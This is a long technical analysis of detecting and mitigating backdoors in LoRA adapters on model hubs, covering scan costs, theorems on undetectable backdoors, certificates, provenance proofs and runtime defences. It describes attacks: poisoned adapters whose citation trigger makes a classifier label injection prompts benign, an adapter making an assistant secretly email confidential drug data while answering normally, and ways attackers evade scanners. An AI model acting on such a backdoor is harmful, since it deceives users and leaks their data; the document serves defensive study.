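| **Calibration runs needed** | | **5,000** | **50,000** |

The evidence fits the gentle spread better than the steep one, at least for language models. The most popular base model has 1.6% of all adapters in the gentle spread and 13% in the steep one. The LoRA-recycling study does not report how many Llama adapters there were before filtering. If the filters removed nine in ten, there were about 9,600, which is between 1% and 5% of the 200,000 to 900,000 adapters that Hugging Face may hold. Under the gentle spread, calibrating for ten base models might cover about a tenth of the hub, and calibrating for a hundred might cover a third. Coverage could be better for image adapters if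 most of them are built on a few generators such as FLUX.1-dev.

### New uploads, new versions and better detectors

Keeping up with new adapters is much easier than clearing the backlog. If 200 to 800 arrive each day, running five-minute probes on all of them takes 17 to 67 GPU-hours, or one to three GPUs running continuously. At $2 per GPU-hour, this costs $33 to $133 a day. A hub could therefore probe every new upload without waiting for a weight-level detector to flag it.

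Each published result should list the hashes of the weights and the configuration file, the version of the base model, the detectors and their cut-offs, and the date of the test. The configuration file needs a hash because changing its scaling factor or base model can change the adapter's behaviour without altering the weights. The user's software can then check the files against the hashes before loading them. If a publisher uploads a new version, the hub can keep offering the last tested one until the new result is ready.

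Rescanning everything with a better weight-level detector takes little compute if calibration is already done. The hub could also store each adapter's singular values to avoid rereading the files. An adapter with 196 updates of rank 16 has 3,136 singular values, or about 12.5 kilobytes. A million such records fit in 12.5 gigabytes, compared with 100 terabytes for the files. The records would not include the directions of the updates, so a detector that used directions would need the original files. Better probes would have to run on the adapters again, with no savings in compute.

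### Who would pay, and which adapters should come first?

A hub is the most efficient place to run the tests. If 10,000 people download an adapter and each runs a five-minute probe, together they use about 833 GPU-hours on a test that the hub could have run once. But the hub would have to pay for a test that mostly benefits its users.

Charging uploaders $1 would pay for a basic agent audit, but it might discourage hobbyists more than attackers. If testing were free, an attacker could upload thousands of adapters designed to raise alarms and exhaust the reviewers, so the hub would need to limit how much testing each account can request.

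Companies that run adapters for customers have a smaller task. At the same assumed prices, the image service with 874 adapters could probe all of them for about $146. Trigger reconstruction for all of them would cost another $874, and one basic agent audit of each would add a further $874 in total. If suitable probes existed for image models, the service could skip the weight-level detector and its calibration.

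If the budget is limited, testing the most-used adapters first would protect more users. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* reports a Gini coefficient of 0.749 for adapter use, where 0 means all adapters are used equally and values near 1 mean a few adapters get almost all the use. Use on a public hub may be similarly uneven, though data from one company's service cannot establish that.

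Download counts alone are a poor way to decide which adapters to test first. Attackers can inflate them, and an attacker who wants to compromise one company needs only one download. A hub could assign most tests by download count but reserve some for randomly chosen adapters, so that unpopular ones might also be tested.

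## Could a clean result ever be a guarantee?

No clean result can currently guarantee that an adapter has no backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that some machine-learning models can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. The proofs discussed here don't cover an ordinary LoRA adapter on a known base model, but they also don't show that a defender can always check one. A clean result also applies only to the file and base model the hub tested, and users often merge, compress or retrain what they download.

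### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details in it, without the bank finding out. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

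Their first theorem is about a tester who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor that this tester can't detect to any classifier, however it was trained. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they exist.

The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a signature and gives the attacker's answer whenever the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to see this happen.

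A tester who can read the weights is more likely to find the backdoor, because the construction in the proof is not designed to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that inspecting the weights would easily reveal that part. The tester still could not produce a working trigger, because the secret key is not in the model.

The second theorem holds even if the tester can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. The main version applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure but replaces the random numbers with others that only look random. To detect the difference, the tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers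 believe are infeasible to solve.

This theorem proves that the backdoor is hidden, but not that it gives the attacker any special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice version, an outsider without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulations.

Later proofs cover more kinds of model but add conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem applies to deep networks and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. It requires a random, frozen first layer, whole-number inputs within a fixed range, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

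In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extend the result to language models, provided that honest developers obfuscate their models too. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can feasibly work out how it produces them. The proof needs a form of obfuscation that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. The clean model used for comparison in that proof has random noise added to its weights.

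### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a different task. Instead of judging a whole model in advance, the defender sees one input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
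2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which.

The random draw in the second step is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the clean and backdoored functions could each pass as a backdoored version of the other, and the defender could not tell which was clean.

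If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the functions the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs for which those functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Calling it d, the defender's best chance of winning is about

1 − constant × d × ε

or one half, if that is higher. The defender reaches it by learning new functions from small samples of the suspect function's own answers. Most samples miss the rare inputs that the attacker changed, so a majority vote among the new functions usually gives the clean answer. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the input is probably a trigger.

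Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that such defenders can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples and ε is small enough. But these defenders cannot always win if the attacker may use any circuit of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist.

The result for unlimited computing power gives a figure for adapters that answer yes or no. The VC dimension cannot exceed the number of bits in the file, because k bits can describe at most 2ᵏ different functions. A 100 MB adapter has 800 million bits. With the constants in the proof, a 99% chance of winning is guaranteed only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one in 1.2 trillion ordinary inputs. A trigger that is an exact five-token phrase could be that rare, but one that includes almost any RFC citation probably isn't.

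This calculation is of little practical use to a hub, because the defender's learning method would take far too long and a real attacker chooses the trigger. Knowing the base model does not solve the problem, because the defender would need the clean version of the adapter to know the right answer. The base model may disagree with the adapter on many inputs simply because the adapter has learned its task.

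### What an attacker can hide by poisoning data

In these proofs, the hardest backdoors to find come from attackers who tamper with a model's weights or random numbers. Most of the detectors described earlier were tested against attackers who only poisoned the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers limited to poisoning cannot get the same protection from detection.

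If an attacker can teach a model which inputs are triggers by training it on labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker could not have taught it to the model either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret value, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the range of scores across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

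| Rule | Backdoored model's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together. With the hard rule, the backdoored models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

But the defender in this experiment received labelled triggers, which a hub does not have. Half of all possible lists were triggers under either rule, whereas a real trigger is rare. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-reconstruction tool to suggest inputs and labelled them by how the backdoored model responded. These labels worked as well as correct ones when the trigger was one or two strings. The method needed more examples when three to eight strings had to appear together, and it usually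 failed with ten.

The proof appears to cover Lelle's attack, because the attack relied only on poisoned examples. It means that a hub with enough examples of the trigger could reconstruct the whole rule, including variants the attacker never tried, but it does not help the hub find the first example.

### Where no theorem applies

A hub that has an adapter and its exact base model knows every number in the update, so the theorem about query-only testers does not limit a weight-level detector. The theorem is more relevant to behavioural detectors that examine only outputs, but its proof adds a signature checker to the model. A LoRA adapter cannot add parts to a model and can only make low-rank changes to existing matrices, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not show that a signature checker would fit into such changes.

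The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from testers who see the weights are also hard to apply to adapters. Proving that a backdoored model looks like a clean one requires a description of what clean models look like. That description is simple when the weights are random numbers from a known distribution, but nobody has one for trained adapters, whose weights depend on the task, the data and the training settings.

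LoRA resembles Bogdanov and colleagues' set-up in one way, since the matrix A also reduces a long list of numbers to a short one. But ordinary training changes A, and the base model's matrix still processes the full list. Two inputs that A reduces to the same short list can therefore still produce different outputs from the layer as a whole.

An adapter's low rank does not guarantee detection either. It limits the functions an adapter can produce, but none of these papers proves that the remaining ones are easy to check. Undetectable backdoors in LoRA adapters have therefore been neither proved possible nor ruled out. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. The same caution is sensible for adapters, though the risk has not been proved mathematically for them.

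### A scanner can help without a guarantee

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that, except in very small problems, no detector can work against every attacker without assumptions about what the attacker does. The paper adds that detection can still succeed in specific situations.

Antivirus software has the same limitation. It misses some new malware, but people use it because many attackers reuse old methods. A backdoor scanner could similarly catch attackers who follow a published poisoning recipe, which takes far less skill than building a cryptographic backdoor.

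How much a clean result should reassure a user depends on what share of attackers the scanner would catch. In the earlier example, one adapter in 10,000 is backdoored, and the scanner has 95% recall against ordinary attackers and a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the chance that an adapter that passes is backdoored if some attackers can always evade the scanner.

| Share of attackers who evade the scanner | Recall over all attackers | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
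|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1 in 198,000 |
| Half | 47.5% | 1 in 18,900 |
| All | 0% | 1 in 9,900 |

A clean result makes a backdoor about 20 times less likely in the first row and is worthless in the last. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because the published tests mostly leave out adaptive attackers.

The comparison with antivirus software also makes backdoor scanners look more reliable than they are. Antivirus companies update their products with malware collected from real attacks. Researchers have no confirmed backdoored adapters from a public hub, so they build their own and hope that real ones are similar.

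### One file on one base model

A scan tests one adapter on one base model, but people often use adapters in other ways, such as merging several to combine their skills. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that a backdoor trained once can survive merging with other adapters. A user who merges five adapters, one of them unscanned, therefore cannot rely on the other four to cancel out a backdoor in the unscanned one.

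Clean results for two separate adapters do not guarantee that the model will be clean when they are merged. The merged update is a new set of matrices with different singular values, which a detector calibrated on single adapters may misjudge. The combined model can also behave in ways that neither adapter causes alone, because each layer's output affects the later layers.

Compressing a model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, can also change its behaviour. So can further training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even purely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training.

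### Too many combinations to test

A hub cannot solve this by testing every combination in advance. Since n adapters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a million adapters form about 500 billion. At five GPU-minutes per pair and $2 per GPU-hour, testing them all would cost about $83 billion.

Most of those pairs would never be used, because people normally merge adapters made for the same base model. The next table counts only pairs that share a base model. The first row uses the public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct that remained in the LoRA-recycling study. The other two rows use the even and steep spreads from the earlier cost estimates.

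| Adapters | Pairs | Cost of testing every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 958 on one base model | 458,403 | $76,000 |
| 1,000 on each of 1,000 base models | 499.5 million | $83 million |
| 134,000 on one base model | 9.0 billion | $1.5 billion |

Testing all the pairs for one moderately popular base model might be affordable. But the same 958 adapters form 146 million groups of three, which would cost about $24 million to test. Users can also choose how strongly each adapter counts in a merge. With ten possible strengths for each adapter, every pair has 100 versions, which raises the cost in the first row to $7.6 million.

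It is more realistic to test a combination when somebody wants to use it. A company that runs adapters for its customers could do this, because it sees which ones they combine. A public hub usually can't, because people merge adapters on their own computers after downloading them.

### What a careful certificate would state

A careful certificate would include the detector's error rates and the conditions of use, as well as the hashes, base model and test details that a hub should publish with every result. The example below is for an imaginary adapter that passed the 20-number detector. The error rates come from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests on Llama.

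| Item | What the certificate would state |
|---|---|
| Files | Full SHA-256 hashes of the weights and the configuration file |
| Base model | Llama-3.2-3B, with the hash of the exact copy |
| Test | 20-number weight-level detector, with its version, cut-off and the date |
| Result | Not flagged |
| Missed backdoors | 0 of 50 in testing; the true rate could be as high as 5.8% |
| False alarms | 0 of 50 in testing; the true rate could be as high as 5.8% |
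| Where these rates apply | Rank-16 adapters that change only the attention matrices in layer 21, with the trigger "cf" or "Important update:", from attackers who did not try to evade the detector |
| Not tested | Behaviour when running, other triggers, merged versions |
| Conditions of use | This base model, with no merging, compression or further training |

The 5.8% figures are 95% upper confidence limits on the detector's error rate when it makes no errors on 50 adapters. They don't measure the chance that this particular adapter has a backdoor.

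The row on where the error rates apply matters most. An ordinary adapter that changes every layer does not meet the conditions in that row, so an accurate certificate would have to list the error rates as unknown. A hub that left the row out would imply that rates measured on a narrow group of laboratory adapters apply to every adapter it hosts.

A certificate for a behavioural test would also need to describe the phrases or prompts the hub tried, since Lelle's detector did much worse when none of its test phrases resembled the trigger. For example, "No response to 21 phrases, including five RFC citations" is much more informative than "passed behavioural testing".

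Publishing the full list would show attackers which phrases to avoid. The hub could instead publish the categories and a hash of the list. If a dispute arose later, it could release the list, and anyone could use the hash to confirm that the hub had not changed it.

The summary that users see should be as limited as the details behind it. "No backdoor found by the tests listed" is accurate, but none of these tests can justify "safe" or "backdoor-free".

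## Could proof of origin or safer ways of running adapters replace detection?

Neither proof of origin nor safer ways of running adapters can fully replace detection. Proof of origin can establish who published an adapter and, with more work, how they trained it, but an adapter trained on poisoned data is still backdoored even if the record of its training is accurate. Safer ways of running adapters are more useful for adapters already on hubs. They limit what a backdoor can do, or block prompts that seem to trigger it, without requiring anyone to decide first whether the adapter is clean.

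### Signatures and component lists

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds the signing key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a model-signing tool that hashes each of a model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list. The tool works with Sigstore, a free service that lets publishers sign without having to protect a long-term key. The publisher logs in to an existing account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate linking a temporary key to that account, and a public log records the signature.

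A valid signature shows that the account holder signed exactly these files. Checking signatures could expose an impostor such as the fake OpenAI repository that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, but only if users checked that the signer was OpenAI, not just that the signature was valid. An attacker could still sign a backdoored adapter with a new account.

A component list records what went into the adapter, including the base model, the datasets and the training code, ideally with a hash for each. If someone later finds that a dataset was poisoned, a hub can search the lists for adapters trained on it. But the list is only the publisher's claim, and a signature doesn't verify it, though it does make a false list harder to disown.

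Red Hat, a company that sells software for running AI systems, recommends both measures in *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026). It claims that nobody virus-scans or signs safetensors files, but Hugging Face does scan uploads, and Red Hat gives no count to support the claim about signing. A bigger problem is that hubs rarely have the original training data, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note, so most component lists would lack their most important entry.

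### Recording or repeating the training

Stronger evidence comes from the training run. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what it ran, using a key built into the chip. The statement can link the hashes of the training program, the data and the finished adapter. Users then have to trust the chip's maker and the isolated program instead of the publisher's word.

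Running everything in such an environment isn't always necessary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that fingerprints the values passing between parts of the model during training, so that trusted hardware can later recompute a random sample of them. The system made training 11% to 36% slower, and a model with 14 billion weights needed 179 to 304 GB of storage per 2,048 training examples. Lelle's runs processed 3,200 examples each. At the same rate, the records for one such run on a 14-billion-weight model would take up 280 to 475 GB, thousands of times the size of a typical adapter.

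Checking a sample can catch a publisher who lies about the data. Lelle's fully reliable backdoor needed 25 poisoned examples among 571, or 4.4%. If a publisher left them out of the declared dataset, an auditor who rechecked 67 randomly chosen examples would have about a 95% chance of checking at least one of the poisoned ones.

Anyone with the data, code and settings can also repeat the training and compare the results. But even without tampering, two runs can produce different files, because graphics processors may add numbers in different orders and the small rounding differences can build up. Xia and colleagues cite a method that removes this variation. In another scheme, several providers do the same training and a referee settles any disagreement, which works as long as at least one provider is honest.

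Adapters are good candidates for repeated training because they are cheap to train. At the training time and price assumed earlier, repeating one adapter's training costs about 33 cents, or $333,000 for a million. That is only twice the estimated cost of probing them all. The main obstacle is that publishers would have to hand over their data.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. It could let a publisher prove how an adapter was trained while keeping the data secret.

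The publisher first commits to the weights and data with a short fingerprint that fixes them without disclosing them. The proof must then cover every calculation in the training step. For matrix multiplication, it uses sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random challenges. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, and a false claim will almost certainly fail one of them. Other functions are harder to express as sums, so the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

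Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this to LoRA in *zkLoRA*. Their proof shows that, in one training step, the model correctly processed the committed examples, calculated the corrections and updated A and B accordingly. They tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one training example per step. Proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the step itself.

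At that speed, proving all 3,200 examples in a run like Lelle's would take 4.5 to 9 days and cost about $220 to $440, even without the commitments. At that rate, a million such proofs would cost at least $220 million, compared with $333,000 to repeat the training. Proving larger batches together might be cheaper.

Liao and colleagues report that checking a proof takes under four seconds, about 1.5% of the proving time. Xia and colleagues, who include one of zkLoRA's developers, ran the system and measured it at 14% to 31%. They also found that a step on a 13-billion-weight model with a 2,048-token input needed more memory than a 40 GB GPU has. Many hobbyists who could train an adapter at home would be unable to produce this proof.

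*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends the proof to cover rules about which data the publisher may use. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished model's score on text that an auditor chooses after the publisher has committed to the weights, without proving how the model was trained.

| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
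| zkLoRA | One LoRA training step on one example | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds, plus commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA training step and the rules on data | Not reported | 17–31 seconds on two to four GPUs |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds for the operations tested |

The third kind of proof is of little use to a hub. It helps when a company keeps its model's weights secret, but a hub already has the adapter and can run the test itself. A backdoored adapter would also pass the test unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in it.

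### Honest training on poisoned data

Suppose Lelle had published the adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples along with a zero-knowledge proof of every training step. Every proof would be valid because each step followed the training procedure, but the backdoor would still work. Rerunning the training or recording it on trusted hardware would not expose the backdoor either, because these methods check the calculation and the poison is in the data.

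If the training data were public, a reviewer could at least inspect it. Someone reading the 571 examples might notice that 25 injection prompts are labelled "benign" and all begin with the same citation. A zero-knowledge proof lets the publisher hide the data, including the examples that are the best evidence of the backdoor.

One solution is to prove that the training data came from an approved source. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes checks that stop a publisher from using examples outside the approved set, changing the training settings, or skipping or repeating steps. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that an answer came from a model trained on data signed by an authority. These systems prevent a publisher from secretly adding poisoned examples, but they depend on the people who approved the data having caught any already in it.

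### Giving a backdoor little to act on

An organisation can also run an adapter it does not fully trust but restrict what the model may do. Red Hat showed the need for such restrictions in September 2026, when it published a reproduction of another research group's attack on an assistant for a pharmaceutical laboratory. The attacker's adapter makes a small Qwen model email confidential drug data to an outside address and then answer the user normally.

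The adapter took about six and a half minutes to train on a consumer graphics card, using 270 examples, 130 of them poisoned. Some of the clean examples taught the model to send ordinary emails correctly, so it wouldn't leak data every time it used email. The trigger was a topic rather than a fixed phrase. In the four test prompts Red Hat reports, the adapted model leaked data on both confidential prompts and behaved normally on the other two, while the base model leaked nothing. The email tool was a harmless imitation that wrote to a file.

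Red Hat recommends loading only approved adapters, identified by their full hashes, from a private store. It also warns about a vLLM setting, off by default, that lets anyone who can reach the server load a new adapter while the server is running. With the setting on, an attacker could load a malicious adapter, trigger it and remove it with three requests, bypassing any vetting of the approved files.

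These measures are sensible, but they mainly stop attackers from introducing an unapproved adapter. The network rule in Red Hat's example limits who can send requests to the model server, but it would not stop an approved adapter with an undetected backdoor from using the email tool to send data out. Red Hat sells the products it recommends, so its claim that they shut down the attack needs independent testing.

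Restricting the email tool would address this attack more directly. In the demonstration, the legitimate emails went to colleagues at the laboratory's own domain, and the stolen data went to an outside address. If the program that carries out the model's requests allowed only internal recipients, it would block the leak whatever the adapter had learned. Alternatively, it could ask the user to confirm each message to an outside address.

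Limiting a model's permissions helps less when its answer is itself the attack. A single wrong label from Lelle's classifier does harm, so the restrictions on tools would have to apply to the system the classifier protects. A coding assistant that writes insecure code poses a similar problem, because someone has to review the code before using it.

### Rejecting prompts instead of adapters

*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026), a paper from Michigan Technological University and two other universities, describes a way to use an adapter that may contain a backdoor. A detector checks each prompt as it arrives and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger. The adapter still processes all other prompts.

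The detector looks at the short list of numbers that A produces for each token, before B expands it. They expected a trigger to make these numbers unusually large at a few tokens. For each matrix that the adapter changes, they calculate

s = M × log(1 + M / mean)

where M is the largest activation at any token in the prompt and the mean is the average over all its tokens. Made-up values show what the formula rewards:

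| Prompt | Largest activation | Mean activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| High throughout | 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| High at one token | 4 | 1 | 6.4 |

Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least, which is about ten in an adapter with 196. For each new prompt, the detector rescales each selected matrix's score by its usual average and spread, then averages the results. It rejects the prompt if the final score is far above those of the 40 ordinary prompts. The defender needs no known triggers or labelled adapters.

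Obidov and Guo tested the detector on 75 backdoored adapters for five base models with about 7 to 13 billion weights. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts that contained triggers and 3.4% of 12,475 clean prompts. Detection depended heavily on which matrices were monitored. Monitoring all of them caught 81% of the triggered prompts, and monitoring a random 5% caught 55%.

Preparing an adapter took about 12 seconds, and checking a prompt took 30 milliseconds. The adapter does not change, so accepted prompts get the same answers as before, and usefulness falls only when the detector rejects clean prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would reject about 340 clean prompts for each triggered one. That could annoy users, but refusing a prompt does less harm than publicly accusing an adapter's publisher.

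The 3.4% rejection rate for clean prompts may not apply to most adapters on a hub. All 75 test adapters had backdoors, so the experiment did not measure how often the detector rejects prompts to a clean adapter. If the scores of clean prompts followed a normal distribution, the threshold should have rejected only about 0.1% of them. The actual rate was more than 30 times as high, which suggests that the 40 general prompts did not represent the test prompts well.

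The method could also miss triggers that do not cause a sharp spike. For example, the trigger topic in Red Hat's demonstration might spread its effect over many words. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth out its activations. The defender has to keep the adapter separate from the base model, because merging them removes the numbers that the detector monitors.

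### Repairing a suspect adapter

Repair methods are meant to weaken a backdoor without identifying its trigger. The simplest is to train the adapted model further on clean examples. Obidov and Guo compared this and six other methods with their own. The table shows how often the model displayed the attacker's chosen behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request.

| Defence | Prompts with a trigger | Clean prompts |
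|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 3.2% |
| LoRAScan | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Further training on clean examples | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| Six other methods, average | 91.2% | Varied |

Further training worked well on average but sometimes did serious damage. For one group of Llama 3 adapters, whose backdoors stopped the model refusing harmful requests, it reduced the attack's success rate from 86% to 52%. But it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered without a trigger from 3% to 52%.

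The comparison may be unfair to some of the other methods. CROW, for example, scored within 0.2 percentage points of the undefended model on every set of triggered prompts, so its settings may have been too mild to have any effect.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, report better results with DeCNIP. It searches for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as though it were harmless, then removes the neurons most involved. Across six language models, removing 0.1% of neurons cut attack success by more than 95%, which would bring a 70% success rate below 3.5%. The repaired models kept an average of 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions.

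Another method, *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), trains a clean model on a small set of trusted examples and merges it with the suspect one. It also adds harmless explanations of key words to each prompt. Chen and colleagues report that this reduced attack success by 98% in the best case. They assume that the defender supplied the original training data and still has some of it, but someone who downloads a stranger's adapter usually has none.

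How well a repair works may also depend on the kind of attack. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen found that training a LoRA adapter on clean data is a poor way to remove a backdoor from a base model, partly because the adapter's changes are too weak. In a survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of a model's development rarely worked against attacks made at another stage.

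A hub or user also can't confirm that a repair has worked without first finding the trigger. Researchers can measure how often the attack still succeeds because they already know the trigger. Repairing every adapter as a precaution would avoid having to pick out the suspicious ones, but it would make the clean ones slightly worse.

### How the alternatives compare with detection

The costs below use the earlier assumptions about computing prices and training time.

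| Approach | Cost | Who must cooperate | Adapters already uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About $2,800 in computing per million adapters, plus calibration and review | The hub | Covered if the hub has the base model and a suitable test |
| Signature | Very little | The publisher, and users who check it | Can fix the current file, but says nothing about its training |
| Signed component list | Mostly the publisher's time | The publisher | Possible if the publisher kept records |
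| Training record from trusted hardware | 11–36% slower training with the sampling system | The publisher | Requires new training |
| Repeated training | About 33 cents per small adapter | The publisher must share the data and settings | Possible if the publisher kept them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | $220–$440 or more per adapter | The publisher | Needs the original data and usually a new run |
| Limited permissions | Engineering work for each application | Whoever runs the application | Covered |
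| Prompt rejection | 12 seconds of preparation and 30 milliseconds per prompt | Whoever runs the model | Covered if the adapter is separate |
| Repair | Extra computing and some lost performance | Whoever runs the model | Covered, but hard to verify |

Hubs could require signatures on new uploads without much expense. Requiring training records would be harder, because many publishers cannot share their data or do not want to. The records for older adapters may no longer exist, so hubs that want to check those adapters still need detectors.

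Limiting a model's permissions is the most practical protection for an organisation that lets the model use tools. A rule restricting whom the model can email, for example, applies to every adapter the organisation loads, including those with backdoors that no detector would find. But each organisation has to set up its own rules, and many people who download adapters run them at home with no such controls.
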